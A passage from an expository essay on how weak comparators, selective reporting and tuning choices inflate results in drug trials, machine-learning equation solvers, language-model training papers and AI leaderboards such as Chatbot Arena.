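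Amado, Wolf and colleagues (2008) did so for panitumumab in *Wild-Type KRAS Is Required for Panitumumab Efficacy in Patients With Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*. The drug cut the rate of progression or death by 55% in patients without a KRAS mutation and by 1% in patients with one (interaction p < 0.0001). Later that year, Karapetis, Khambata-Ford and colleagues (2008) reported results from a separate trial in *K-ras Mutations and Benefit from Cetuximab in Advanced Colorectal Cancer*. Among patients without the mutation, median survival was 9.5 months with cetuximab and 4.8 months without it. Among patients with the mutation, it was 4.5 months with cetuximab and 4.6 months without it.

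Nobody had planned these subgroups when the trials began. But the hypothesis came from other patients and from the biology of the drugs, it predicted which group would benefit, and it involved a single characteristic with no threshold that researchers could adjust. In 2009 the FDA changed the labels of both drugs to advise against using them in patients whose tumours have these mutations.

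## Antipsychotic drug trials and the choice of comparator

InterMune looked for a better result after its trial had failed. A company can also improve its chances before a trial starts by testing its drug against a weak comparator. Prespecification does not prevent this, because the company can register an unfair comparison in advance and follow the plan exactly.

Trials of schizophrenia drugs provide good evidence of the problem because competing companies have tested the same pairs of drugs. By the early 2000s, second-generation antipsychotics had largely replaced older drugs in many countries, and manufacturers were testing them against each other. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, searched MEDLINE up to September 2003 and some conference proceedings up to February 2004. They found 42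 reports, 33 of them on company-funded trials. They excluded one trial in which the company had no say over the data and two reports without abstracts. In the other 30 abstracts, they hid the doses and replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B". Two physicians who did not know who had paid for each trial then rated which drug the abstract favoured.

The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 abstracts, and the two physicians agreed on the winner every time. Of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts, 19 favoured the sponsor's drug. If each abstract had been equally likely to favour either drug, a split at least as lopsided as 27 to 3 would occur about once in 120,000 tries.

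According to Gulf News' *Are drug studies fudged?*, Eli Lilly funded five studies comparing its drug olanzapine with Janssen's risperidone, and all five favored olanzapine. Janssen funded four studies of the same two drugs, and three favored risperidone. Having the better drug could explain one company's results but not both, since the two drugs can't each be better than the other.

### Three winners in a circle

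The circle in the paper's title is more of a slogan than a finding. The pairs of drugs that Heres and colleagues tabulate do not include quetiapine, and the contradictions they document involve two drugs at a time. But the circle makes the logic easy to see. If μ is the average improvement that a drug produces in a given group of patients at a given dose, then for any three drugs A, B and C

(μA − μB) + (μB − μC) + (μC − μA) = 0.

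The three differences cannot all be positive, so A cannot beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Chance alone is a poor explanation for three such results. If three equally precise trials each only just reach significance, the sum of their differences is 3.4 standard errors away from zero, which has a p-value of about 0.0007. (Chance becomes a better explanation if companies run many trials and publish the ones they like.)

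All three results can still be accurate if the doses, patients or outcomes differ between trials. Suppose drugs A, B and C are equally effective, and each improves patients' symptom scores by 20 points at its best dose and by 15 at a poor one. Each company compares its own drug at the best dose with the next company's drug at the poor dose. All three can then truthfully report a 5-point advantage, but their papers don't help a doctor choose which drug to prescribe.

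### Ways to handicap a rival

Two members of Heres's team, who did know the sponsors, read the full reports looking for choices of this kind.

The most obvious problem was the choice of doses. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without working any better. Janssen's own trials used 2 to 6 mg. Its competitors consistently used higher doses of risperidone in their trials, and some allowed up to 12 mg. One comparison of ziprasidone with risperidone excluded the 4 mg dose, although a recent analysis had recommended it. The planners of the earliest trials can be excused, since they probably did not have the dose studies yet.

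Other trials used too low a dose of the competing drug. A comparison of ziprasidone with olanzapine in hospital patients capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which ruled out the 20 mg dose that Heres and colleagues call the most effective. In several trials of clozapine, including a 1998 comparison with risperidone in patients whom other drugs had not helped, the average dose stayed below 400 mg a day. Earlier studies of such patients had found doses of up to 600 or even 900 mg effective. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later found clozapine superior to risperidone at doses above 400 mg a day, so the low dose may well have affected the 1998 result.

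The speed of dose increases matters too. Doctors have to raise risperidone and clozapine in steps, but they can start olanzapine at a full dose. In a trial of a few weeks, raising the competing drug's dose slowly leaves it less time to work, while raising it quickly makes side effects more likely. Heres and colleagues cite ten trials in which the schedule may have biased the comparison, including a 2001 trial of risperidone and olanzapine.

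A company with a newer drug can also enrol patients whom the older one has already failed to help. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when it became the comparator for several newer drugs, as in QUEST, a trial of quetiapine. The researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded people who had not responded to risperidone before. Randomisation does not solve this problem, because it spreads those patients evenly between the groups, but only one group gets the drug that did not work for them. Suppose each drug helps 60% of patients who are new to it, a fifth of the participants have already taken risperidone without success, and risperidone helps only 10% of that fifth the second time. The trial would then show a 60% response to the new drug and 50% to risperidone, though the two are equally good.

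A company can make a trial's result predictable by choosing which outcome to measure. Olanzapine often causes weight gain, so a company whose drug has little effect on weight can be fairly sure of winning a trial that compares the two on weight. Heres and colleagues doubt that such trials are appropriate, because researchers should randomise patients only when they are substantially uncertain which treatment is better. One trial in their collection, a long-term comparison of aripiprazole and olanzapine on weight, is also one they cite for its high methodological standards, so a trial can be well run even when its result is predictable.

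Companies can also choose a lenient threshold for calling two drugs equivalent. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and its planners decide how much worse is acceptable. The ziprasidone trial that excluded the 4 mg dose of risperidone set the threshold at just over 60% of risperidone's effect, so a drug could be more than a third less effective and still pass.

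### How much of the advantage comes from the comparator?

Heres and colleagues found these features in the trials but could not show that they changed the results. They said that only repeating a trial without the suspected bias could show this. They thought most of the problems were subtle and did not accuse sponsors of trying to mislead. They also found that company trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients per group.

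Disputes about doses also arise in independently funded trials. CATIE, a trial funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health, compared several antipsychotics over 18 months. MDedge's *Which antipsychotic do I choose next?* reports that 64% of patients on olanzapine stopped taking it, compared with 74% on risperidone, 79% on ziprasidone and 82% on quetiapine. Some psychiatrists attribute olanzapine's lead to differences in relative dose. According to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, the average dose of ziprasidone was 30% below the usual equivalent of the olanzapine dose.

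In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom tried to isolate the effect of sponsorship by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressant Effexor, which beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

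If weak comparators were the main cause of the gap, differences in the trials' recorded features should explain much of it. Oostrom found that they did not, but that publication bias was important. Weak comparators could still contribute, because a dataset of trial features can easily omit a dose schedule that favours one drug. But the findings suggest that unpublished trials account for a large part of the gap, and preregistration helps more with unpublished trials than with weak comparators.

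Heres and colleagues propose asking the comparator drug's manufacturer to suggest the dose and schedule. That company knows the drug best and has good reason to want it to do well.

### Comparing all the drugs at once

A doctor choosing among eight drugs needs a ranking, and few trials test more than two or three. Network meta-analysis combines all the trials, using indirect comparisons as well as direct ones. If d_AB is the average advantage of A over B, trials of A against B and of B against C give an indirect estimate of A's advantage over C:

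indirect d_AC = d_AB + d_BC.

Its squared standard error is the sum of the squared standard errors of the two parts. If other trials have compared A with C directly, the analyst can use the same z test that compares a drug's effects in two subgroups to check whether the two estimates agree.

In the invented example, A beats B by 5 points and B beats C by 5, so the indirect estimate is that A beats C by 10. In the direct trial, C beats A by 5. The 15-point gap shows that the trials cannot all be measuring the same thing, but not which of them is at fault. The analyst would next compare the trials' doses, patients and sponsors, or treat a low and a high dose of one drug as separate treatments.

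The check fails when the bias is consistent. Suppose A's manufacturer runs trials that handicap both B and C by 5 points, and an independent trial correctly finds B and C equal. The indirect estimate of A's advantage over C is 5 + 0 = 5, and the direct estimate is also 5. The two estimates agree, and A ranks first even though it is no better than B or C. If no trial has compared A with C directly, there is no loop of trials to check.

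Pooling trials does not reliably cancel the bias either. Opposite biases partly offset each other when two companies run similar numbers of trials, as Lilly and Janssen did. But Wyeth funded 14 of the 17 trials of Effexor and Prozac in ScienceBlog's example, so an average of all 17 would mostly reflect Wyeth's choices. Unpublished trials also cannot offset the bias in published ones.

The pooled analysis that found the dose effect for clozapine combined 78 head-to-head studies with 13,558 participants and compared each pair of drugs separately. Olanzapine was more effective than risperidone, and both were more effective than quetiapine, so the ranking was not circular. CATIE put the three drugs in the same order. That agreement is some evidence for the ranking, but CATIE's doses may have favoured olanzapine too, in which case a shared bias could explain the agreement.

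### Substandard control arms in cancer trials

In cancer research, the usual test of a comparator is whether it was standard care, the treatment patients would normally have received outside the trial. *Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Hilal, Sonbol and Prasad, 2019) examined 95 cancer drug approvals that the FDA made between January 2013 and July 2018 on the basis of randomised trials. In 16 of them (17%), the control group got substandard treatment. Eleven of the 16 used a control drug known to be worse than an available alternative or did not allow combinations. Four let doctors choose the control treatment but left out a recommended option, and one repeated a treatment patients had already had, though it was known not to help a second time.

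Later counts vary widely. In *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied trials in China. One of their examples is a trial that tested a drug for HER2-positive breast cancer against a placebo plus chemotherapy, although the Chinese guideline already recommended drugs that target HER2. In *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories* (2026), Glaus, Meier and colleagues returned to American approvals but used the standard of Germany's Federal Joint Committee, which decides what each new drug should be compared with.

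| What the researchers counted | How they defined standard care | Substandard control |
|---|---|---|
| US approvals based on randomised trials, 2013–2018 (Hilal and colleagues) | Guidelines and literature a year before enrolment began | 16 of 95 (17%) |
| Trials in China, 2016–2021 (Zhang and colleagues) | Mainly Chinese guidelines issued before ethical approval | 60 of 453 (13%) |
| Approved uses of new US drugs, 2010–2024 (Glaus and colleagues) | The German committee's later assessment | 35 of 110 (32%) |

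The rise from 17% to 32% does not show that American trials got worse. The newer study counts a drug if any of its patient groups had an inappropriate comparator. The committee also usually decides years after a trial begins, so a comparator that was standard at the start can fail the German test but pass Hilal's.

The evidence of a decline is better for Europe, where Glaus, Herrle and colleagues (2026), in *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials*, applied one standard to drugs for all diseases. The share of approved uses with an appropriate comparator for at least one patient group fell from 78% in 2011–2012 to 39% in 2023–2024. Much of the fall came from trials with no control group, whose share rose from 3% to 25%. The share with only inappropriate comparators also rose, from 19% to 36%, but that increase was not statistically significant after adjustment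 for disease type and approval route.

It is harder to establish whether weak controls produce more successes. In China, all 12 published trials with a substandard control met their main goal, compared with 78 of the 93 others (84%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with only 12 trials in the substandard group, it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.208).

A good control arm can also become a weak comparator if its patients don't get the next effective drug when their assigned treatment stops working, as they normally would outside a trial. Targeted Oncology's *Postprogression Access to Effective Targeted Therapy Tied to OS Benefit* (2026) describes an analysis of 52 trials of first treatments for advanced cancer, in which an average of only 42% of control patients got an effective therapy after their disease progressed. In trials of targeted drugs, the new drug's survival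 benefit tended to be larger where fewer control patients got such a therapy. Immunotherapy trials showed no such link.

### When an older drug or a placebo is fair

One of Glaus and colleagues' examples of an inappropriate comparator shows how a trial's timing can make its comparison misleading. The trial compared the melanoma drug encorafenib, combined with binimetinib, with vemurafenib alone, while the German committee wanted a comparison with one of two other combinations for untreated patients. The trial began screening patients in December 2013, shortly before the FDA approved the first of those combinations, so its planners could hardly have used either as the standard treatment. Even so, doctors reading the result years later had no direct evidence that the new combination was better than the ones they were prescribing.

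Standard care also differs between countries. Friends of Cancer Research's *Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2025) points out that approvals, guidelines and insurance coverage vary, and that there are often several acceptable treatments rather than a single best one. Fifteen of the 16 substandard trials in Hilal's study were international. A trial with a comparator that is reasonable where most of the patients live may provide little evidence of the drug's benefit to patients in the United States, where the company is seeking approval.

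Regulators may want a placebo group even when effective drugs exist, particularly in psychiatry, where many patients improve on a placebo and trials sometimes fail to detect the effect of a drug that works. If a new antipsychotic and an old one do equally well, the result could mean that both worked or that neither did, and a placebo group helps to distinguish these possibilities. Comparing the new drug with a placebo does not show whether it is better than the old one. Some of the trials that Heres and colleagues collected made both comparisons possible by including a placebo and a rival drug, as in a trial of aripiprazole that also included risperidone.

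The right comparator can also change as companies extend a drug to new patients. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* reviews trials of abiraterone and enzalutamide for advanced prostate cancer. In the first trials, control patients received a placebo after chemotherapy had failed. The review calls this acceptable but debatable, because a few modestly effective treatments were already in use. Later trials again compared the drugs with a placebo, this time in patients who had not yet had chemotherapy, which the review calls inappropriate.

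## Machine-learning equation solvers and weak baselines

A computer scientist who proposes a new method usually chooses what to compare it with, much as a drug company chooses a comparator. Over the past decade, many researchers have trained neural networks to predict how fluids move and reported that the networks are tens to thousands of times faster than standard numerical methods. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) checked the comparisons behind these claims.

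Partial differential equations describe how fluids move by relating changes over time to differences across space. Standard software solves them approximately by dividing space into a grid and time into short steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A neural network trained on many such simulations can produce an approximate answer directly. McGreivy and Hakim think speed is the only advantage such a network might have, since networks are often less stable and less accurate on unfamiliar problems.

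### Two rules for a fair race

In a two-dimensional simulation, halving the resolution in each direction leaves a quarter as many cells and usually allows time steps twice as long, so the computation falls to about an eighth. Halving the resolution three times makes the same solver run about 500 times faster, but less accurately. Someone who ignored the loss of accuracy could truthfully report a 500-fold speedup without having improved the solver.

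McGreivy and Hakim's first rule is therefore to compare two methods at equal accuracy or equal runtime. Their second is to use a numerical method that is efficient for the problem, because some standard methods are orders of magnitude slower than others.

They searched for papers by going through the publications of every researcher they knew of in the field, adding those researchers' co-authors, and checking the papers that cited two key articles. By April 2023 they had 258 researchers and 358 candidate papers. Of these papers, 82 compared a network's speed with that of a standard method on a fluid-related equation. The network was faster in 76, slower in 4, and had mixed results in 2.

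Of the 76 winners, 60 (79%) had a weak baseline, 2 were doubtful and 14 seemed fair. In 25 of the 60, the researchers used an inefficient numerical method as the baseline. The other 35 broke only the rule about equal accuracy or runtime, which a reader can often check without knowing much about numerical methods.

None of the 14 papers with fair comparisons had a headline speed-up of more than fivefold, while one of the 60 with weak baselines claimed a million-fold speed-up.

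These verdicts are McGreivy and Hakim's own judgements. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and emailed the papers' authors to ask about mistakes. They received 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven agreed with them, six disagreed and two added information. McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries in their main table as a result.

### From 440 times faster to seven

The most cited paper in the review introduced the Fourier neural operator and described it as up to three orders of magnitude faster than traditional solvers. On one flow problem, the network took 0.005 seconds and the standard solver took 2.2 seconds, or 440 times as long. But the solver was run at a much higher accuracy than the network achieved.

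McGreivy and Hakim solved the problem with another efficient method on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, storing eight numbers per cell to represent variation within it. At equal accuracy, the network was seven times faster. That comparison still favored the network, which ran on a graphics processor while the solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor.

The correction also changes how often someone would have to use the network before it saved any time overall. If C is the time spent generating training data and training the network, t the standard solver's runtime and s the speed-up, the network breaks even after

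N = C / (t(1 − 1/s))

uses. Suppose C is ten hours. With the original figures, each use saves about 2.2 seconds and the network breaks even after about 16,400 uses. With the corrected ones, the solver takes about 0.035 seconds, each use saves 0.03, and breaking even takes 1.2 million.

Comparing against an inefficient method can exaggerate a speedup even when the accuracy is equal. Kochkov and colleagues, for example, reported that their network solved a two-dimensional flow 40 to 80 times faster than a finite-volume method, a common general-purpose technique.

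| Baseline | Speed relative to the original baseline | What is left of an 80-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-volume method (original) | 1 | 80 times faster |
| Discontinuous Galerkin method | 20 to 40 times faster | 2 to 4 times faster |
| Pseudo-spectral method | over 80 times faster | slightly slower |

The middle row is approximate because the timings come from different kinds of processor. The original researchers had compared a similar network with a pseudo-spectral method and found the network slower.

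McGreivy and Hakim retested ten papers. The networks lost in seven, in two cases by a factor of about 1,000. Two kept a sevenfold lead, and the tenth still needed two to four times fewer grid values than its rival, down from four to eight times. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on simple problems, so the results are weak evidence about harder ones. Hakim, who designed the stronger baselines, develops such methods, so the network researchers could object that only one side of the new comparisons had a specialist. The code is public, so they can try to do better.

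### Results that go unreported

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for unfavourable results. Of 232 abstracts that described how well a method had worked, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both good and bad, and none mentioned only bad. They say this share of positive results is unusually high compared with other sciences.

McGreivy and Hakim then examined physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique known to be slow. On most problems, these networks take hours or days to reach good accuracy, whereas standard software takes minutes at most. They collected 60 papers that had used standard software to check the network's accuracy, so the researchers must have known how fast the software was. Only seven of these papers compared efficiency anywhere, and only five (8%) did so in the abstract. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win over a standard method, 61 (80%) announced it in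 the abstract.

This contrast comes partly from how the papers were chosen. The 76 papers had to compare speeds to be included in the review, and the 60 did not. Of the seven slow-network papers that compared speeds, five (71%) put the comparison in the abstract, which is close to 80%. A fairer test would include researchers with fast networks who never mentioned speed, but the review excluded them.

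The 53 papers with no comparison are still a problem for outsiders, who may not know that the technique is slow, though specialists may have thought this too obvious to mention. Three of the 76 winning papers provide more direct evidence of selective reporting. They compared their network with a strong baseline in the body but quoted the result against a weaker one in the abstract.

### Language models that started higher than reported

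When researchers train a language model further, the natural baseline is the same model before the extra training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the training makes the kinds of answers that earn rewards more likely. Researchers then report how much the model's score has risen.

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the scores each paper reported for its models before training with scores from the model's developer or from independent standardised tests. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were far too low, and in quite a few the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. They suspected ordinary causes, such as an unsuitable prompt, a limit that cut answers short, or software that failed to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected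 format.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training with even random rewards greatly improved the performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The paper gave the model's score before this training as 49.4%, but the standardised figure was 64.3%, and other groups had also measured it at about 64%.

| What the training rewarded | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
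|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.2% | 28.8 points | 13.9 points |
| Incorrect answers | 74.0% | 24.6 points | 9.7 points |
| Random answers | 70.8% | 21.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Answers in the right format | 65.8% | 16.4 points | 1.5 points |

Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, makes the same adjustment in round numbers. Rewarding only the format brought the model's score almost exactly to what it should have been at the start. This fits Chandak and colleagues' suspicion that much of the training taught the model to cope with the test.

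The last column is based on the assumption that a better test would have raised only the starting score. Chandak and colleagues did not retest the trained models, which might also have scored a few points higher on a better test. Their comparison shows that the published gains are unreliable, but does not establish how large the true gains are.

The Spurious Rewards team replied in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that their results held up with several prompts. They also reported that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4% over its default prompt. That makes the 21.4-point rise after training on random rewards look much less impressive. The version of the Spurious Rewards paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives the 21.4-point figure. The team has always argued that random rewards bring out abilities the model already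 has rather than teach it mathematics. Chandak and colleagues would reply that a better prompt can bring out those abilities too.

The right starting score is also uncertain. *Position* (2025) argues that a base model's output may not be an attempt to answer the question, since the model has learned only to continue text. A higher score after training can then reflect better reasoning or just a greater tendency to follow instructions. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), some test questions had probably leaked into the Qwen models' training data, and on a new set of problems only accurate rewards produced steady improvements beyond the original model's performance.

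Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did retest trained models, and the standardised scores come from their paper, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. On a 30-question mathematics exam, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points, and when they repeated the test with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was 5 to 15 points. Several small models that had gone through reinforcement learning scored within the range of the model they started from. Training base models brought larger gains, but the results were often still below those of Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions. Supervised training, in which a model imitates worked solutions, gave more consistent improvements.

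### More rivals and fewer wins

A comparison can also be weak because it includes too few baselines. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) examined 28 papers from 1994 to 2025 on methods for choosing which columns of a dataset to use in a prediction. They calculated each new method's win rate, the percentage of datasets on which it beat every baseline.

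| Period | Average datasets | Average baselines | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 75.7% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 68.5% |

Across the papers, the win rate fell as the number of datasets or baselines rose. Those two counts and the number of new methods in each paper together accounted for 33% of the variation in win rates. Ebiele and colleagues warn that researchers with enough computing power could test on many datasets and report only the ones where their method wins. They add that real improvement is harder now that the field has matured.

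Win rates decline partly because methods are compared with more baselines. A method that is only as good as its rivals will beat all of them on an average of one third of datasets if there are two rivals, but only one ninth if there are eight. A lower win rate can therefore be stronger evidence that a method is better. The 1994 paper reported a 100% win rate on two datasets against two baselines, which would happen about 11% of the time if all three methods were equally good. A 2020 paper had a win rate of only 33%, but its method beat all eleven baselines on 5 of 15 datasets, which would happen less than 1% of the time by chance.

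Only 6 of the 28 papers compared the new method with the obvious alternative of using every column. In those six, the new method did better on an average of 74% of the datasets. This figure suggests that new methods usually beat using every column, although Ebiele and colleagues conclude that most cannot.

The 28 papers are not a random sample, because Ebiele and colleagues chose them partly from their own experience. Still, they note that the same methods get more mixed results when independent researchers test them. They describe a similar pattern in research on how much each piece of training data is worth. Each paper's own method came out clearly best in that paper's tests, but no method won overall in a 2023 comparison. Heres and colleagues found much the same when rival drug companies tested the same pair of drugs.

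### Weak baselines without bad faith

Researchers must choose settings for most learning methods before training, and they naturally spend longer choosing them for their own method. Suppose two methods are equally good, and changing the settings of either one shifts its score randomly, with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher who tries 50 settings of the new method and 5 of the old one, and reports the best score for each, can expect the new method to lead by about 1.1 points. If the researcher chose the settings by their scores on the test data, part of that lead is luck. If the researcher used other data to choose them, the improvement may be real, but the old method would also have improved with as much tuning.

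Ebiele and colleagues give an example from deep learning on tables of data. In a 2024 paper, researchers reported beating two older methods based on decision trees, but they had tried a narrower range of settings for those methods than an earlier study that found tree methods performed better. Tree methods train much faster than neural networks, so tuning them thoroughly would have taken comparatively little time.

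A rival's score copied from an earlier paper may effectively come from a different test than the new method's score, even if copying seems fairer because the rival's inventors had every reason to tune it well. Hochlehnert and colleagues list models whose developers allowed about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) per answer and others whose developers allowed 32,768. Some developers ran each question once, while others averaged 64 attempts. Rerunning every rival avoids this problem but gives the new method's inventors control over how well the rivals do. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists this control as a risk, along with the freedom to choose the competitors and the benchmarks.

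Lack of expertise probably explains many of the inefficient solvers. McGreivy and Hakim say that even experienced specialists find it hard to predict which numerical method will be fastest on a given equation, and that numerical analysts publish too few benchmarks to help. They attribute unequal accuracy more to researchers' freedom in analysing and presenting results. Researchers who hope to show that machine learning is useful have little reason to keep looking once they find a comparison that favours it, and journals and employers reward them for stopping there.

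### What a reader can check

A claimed speed-up should come with the accuracy of both methods, preferably as a graph of accuracy against running time. Readers can also check whether both methods ran on the same kind of hardware, whether a specialised network is being compared with a general-purpose package, and whether the baseline in the abstract is the strongest one in the paper. When a paper reports gains from further training a language model, readers can compare its score for the original model with scores published elsewhere. A gap of 15 points between them, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is a reason to distrust the reported gain, even if nobody knows what caused the gap.

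Tuning is harder to check because authors often leave out the details. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for research that uses machine learning to support scientific claims. Authors who follow it describe how they tuned their models and justify their baselines. A useful description would give the number of settings they tried for each method, including the old methods.

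A non-specialist can't tell from any of this whether a faster numerical method exists. McGreivy and Hakim cite one of Kochkov and colleagues' graphs as a good example of how to plot computing time against accuracy, even though the baseline in that paper was more than 80 times slower than the best alternative. They advise researchers who are unsure of the best baseline to consult or work with specialists, and to admit any remaining doubt in the paper. Heres and colleagues similarly suggested letting the rival manufacturer choose the dose in drug trials.

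## Language-model launches and the choice of which scores to report

A company that launches a language model chooses which rival models to include in its charts, and a weak rival makes its model look better, just as comparison with a slow solver makes a neural network look better. The company also chooses which version of its own model to include, which tests to report and which settings to use.

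Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. A developer could see all its variants' scores and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues identified the variants from about 5,800 battles they collected, but they could not see the private scores, so they do not know how much Meta gained. The software developer Simon Willison also notes that the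 Llama 4 model that scored so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released.

### The best of 27

Even if all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would differ, because different voters judge each one on different questions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the top score will on average be 2.0 standard errors too high. This excess grows slowly with the number of variants, from 1.5 standard errors for ten to 2.2 for fifty.

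Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. At that precision, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead corresponds to only a 53% win rate, but it would be enough to pass several competitors.

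Variants usually differ in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 11 points and the standard error is also 11, the top scorer of 27 will score about 31 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead will be luck.

Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. If the simulated scores were roughly normal, the first figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Both standard deviations are much larger than the error in the test of identical models, so the simulation is a poor guide to how much luck alone can add.

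### The operators' reply

The company that runs the leaderboard, now called Arena, objected that the researchers had picked the simulation's variance arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises the best score by about 11 points. That implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 27 variants would gain about 10 points.

Arena added that the bias disappears as new votes come in. This regression to the mean does happen, but its speed depends on how the operators treat the old votes. Pooling 3,000 votes from before the release with 3,000 from after it leaves about half of the bias, while counting only the new votes removes it all. Either way, the correction may come after the launch-day news coverage.

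Arena pointed out that the identical models' confidence intervals overlap, so the 17-point gap between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because developers exploit noise by publishing the best of several scores.

Arena also defended private testing as a way for developers to find their best model. Singh and colleagues would reply that the best model on the Arena may not be the best elsewhere. When they trained a model with more Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

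The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could run several at once. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's system could handle.

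LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, updated its policy that September. If voters judged a model before its release, the company now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. It also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers can still test several variants and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the company to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

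### Choosing the datasets

A developer with only one model can still choose which tests to report. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this helps. It runs thirteen forecasting methods, from simple classical ones to large neural networks, on thirteen datasets and looks for the small group of datasets on which each method ranks highest. Papers in this field typically use four datasets, and there are 715 ways to choose four from thirteen.

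With three datasets chosen to favor a particular method, seven of the thirteen methods could come first and twelve could finish in the top three. With four datasets, six methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could finish in the top three. Using six datasets made it harder to present the wrong method as the best, but 77% could still reach the top three. Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet each could come first on a selection of five. ETS, a classical method, was among the most consistent.

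These percentages measure the opportunity to choose favourable datasets. Roque and colleagues did not show that anyone had searched for such datasets, and they count a small, unrepresentative selection as cherry-picking even if the researcher made it at random.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a standard collection of datasets for classifying time series, gives a deliberately silly example. The archive's maintainers invented a method that throws away the first quarter of every series before comparing them. It did worse than the ordinary method over the whole archive, but beat it on all twenty datasets they chose to report. Such datasets are easy to find, because a change that does harm on three datasets out of four will still help on about 21 out of 85.

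The maintainers had noticed a paper that used 48 of the 85 datasets then in the archive. They accepted that there might have been a harmless reason, but said that an outsider has essentially no way to tell.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, had made the same point about language models. They ranked about 55 models on each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Six different models came first in at least one selection. Six out of 55 is a much smaller share than six out of 13, so choosing tasks would have helped only a few of these models to first place. Second and third place varied more, and the 70 selections produced almost 60 different top threes.

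SuperGLUE at least has a fixed list of tasks. Dehghani and colleagues were more worried about fields such as recommender systems, where researchers had no agreed list and could choose tests that suited their model.

### Which benchmarks do developers leave out?

Companies that launch language models can also choose which scores to report. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that eleven developers mentioned in the announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks found, 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, were widely used.

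This makes models hard to compare, but it doesn't prove that developers hid bad results. The study covers models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and these need different tests. It leaves out model cards, the technical documents in which developers often report more scores. Baack and colleagues also could not see which tests a company had run but chosen not to report.

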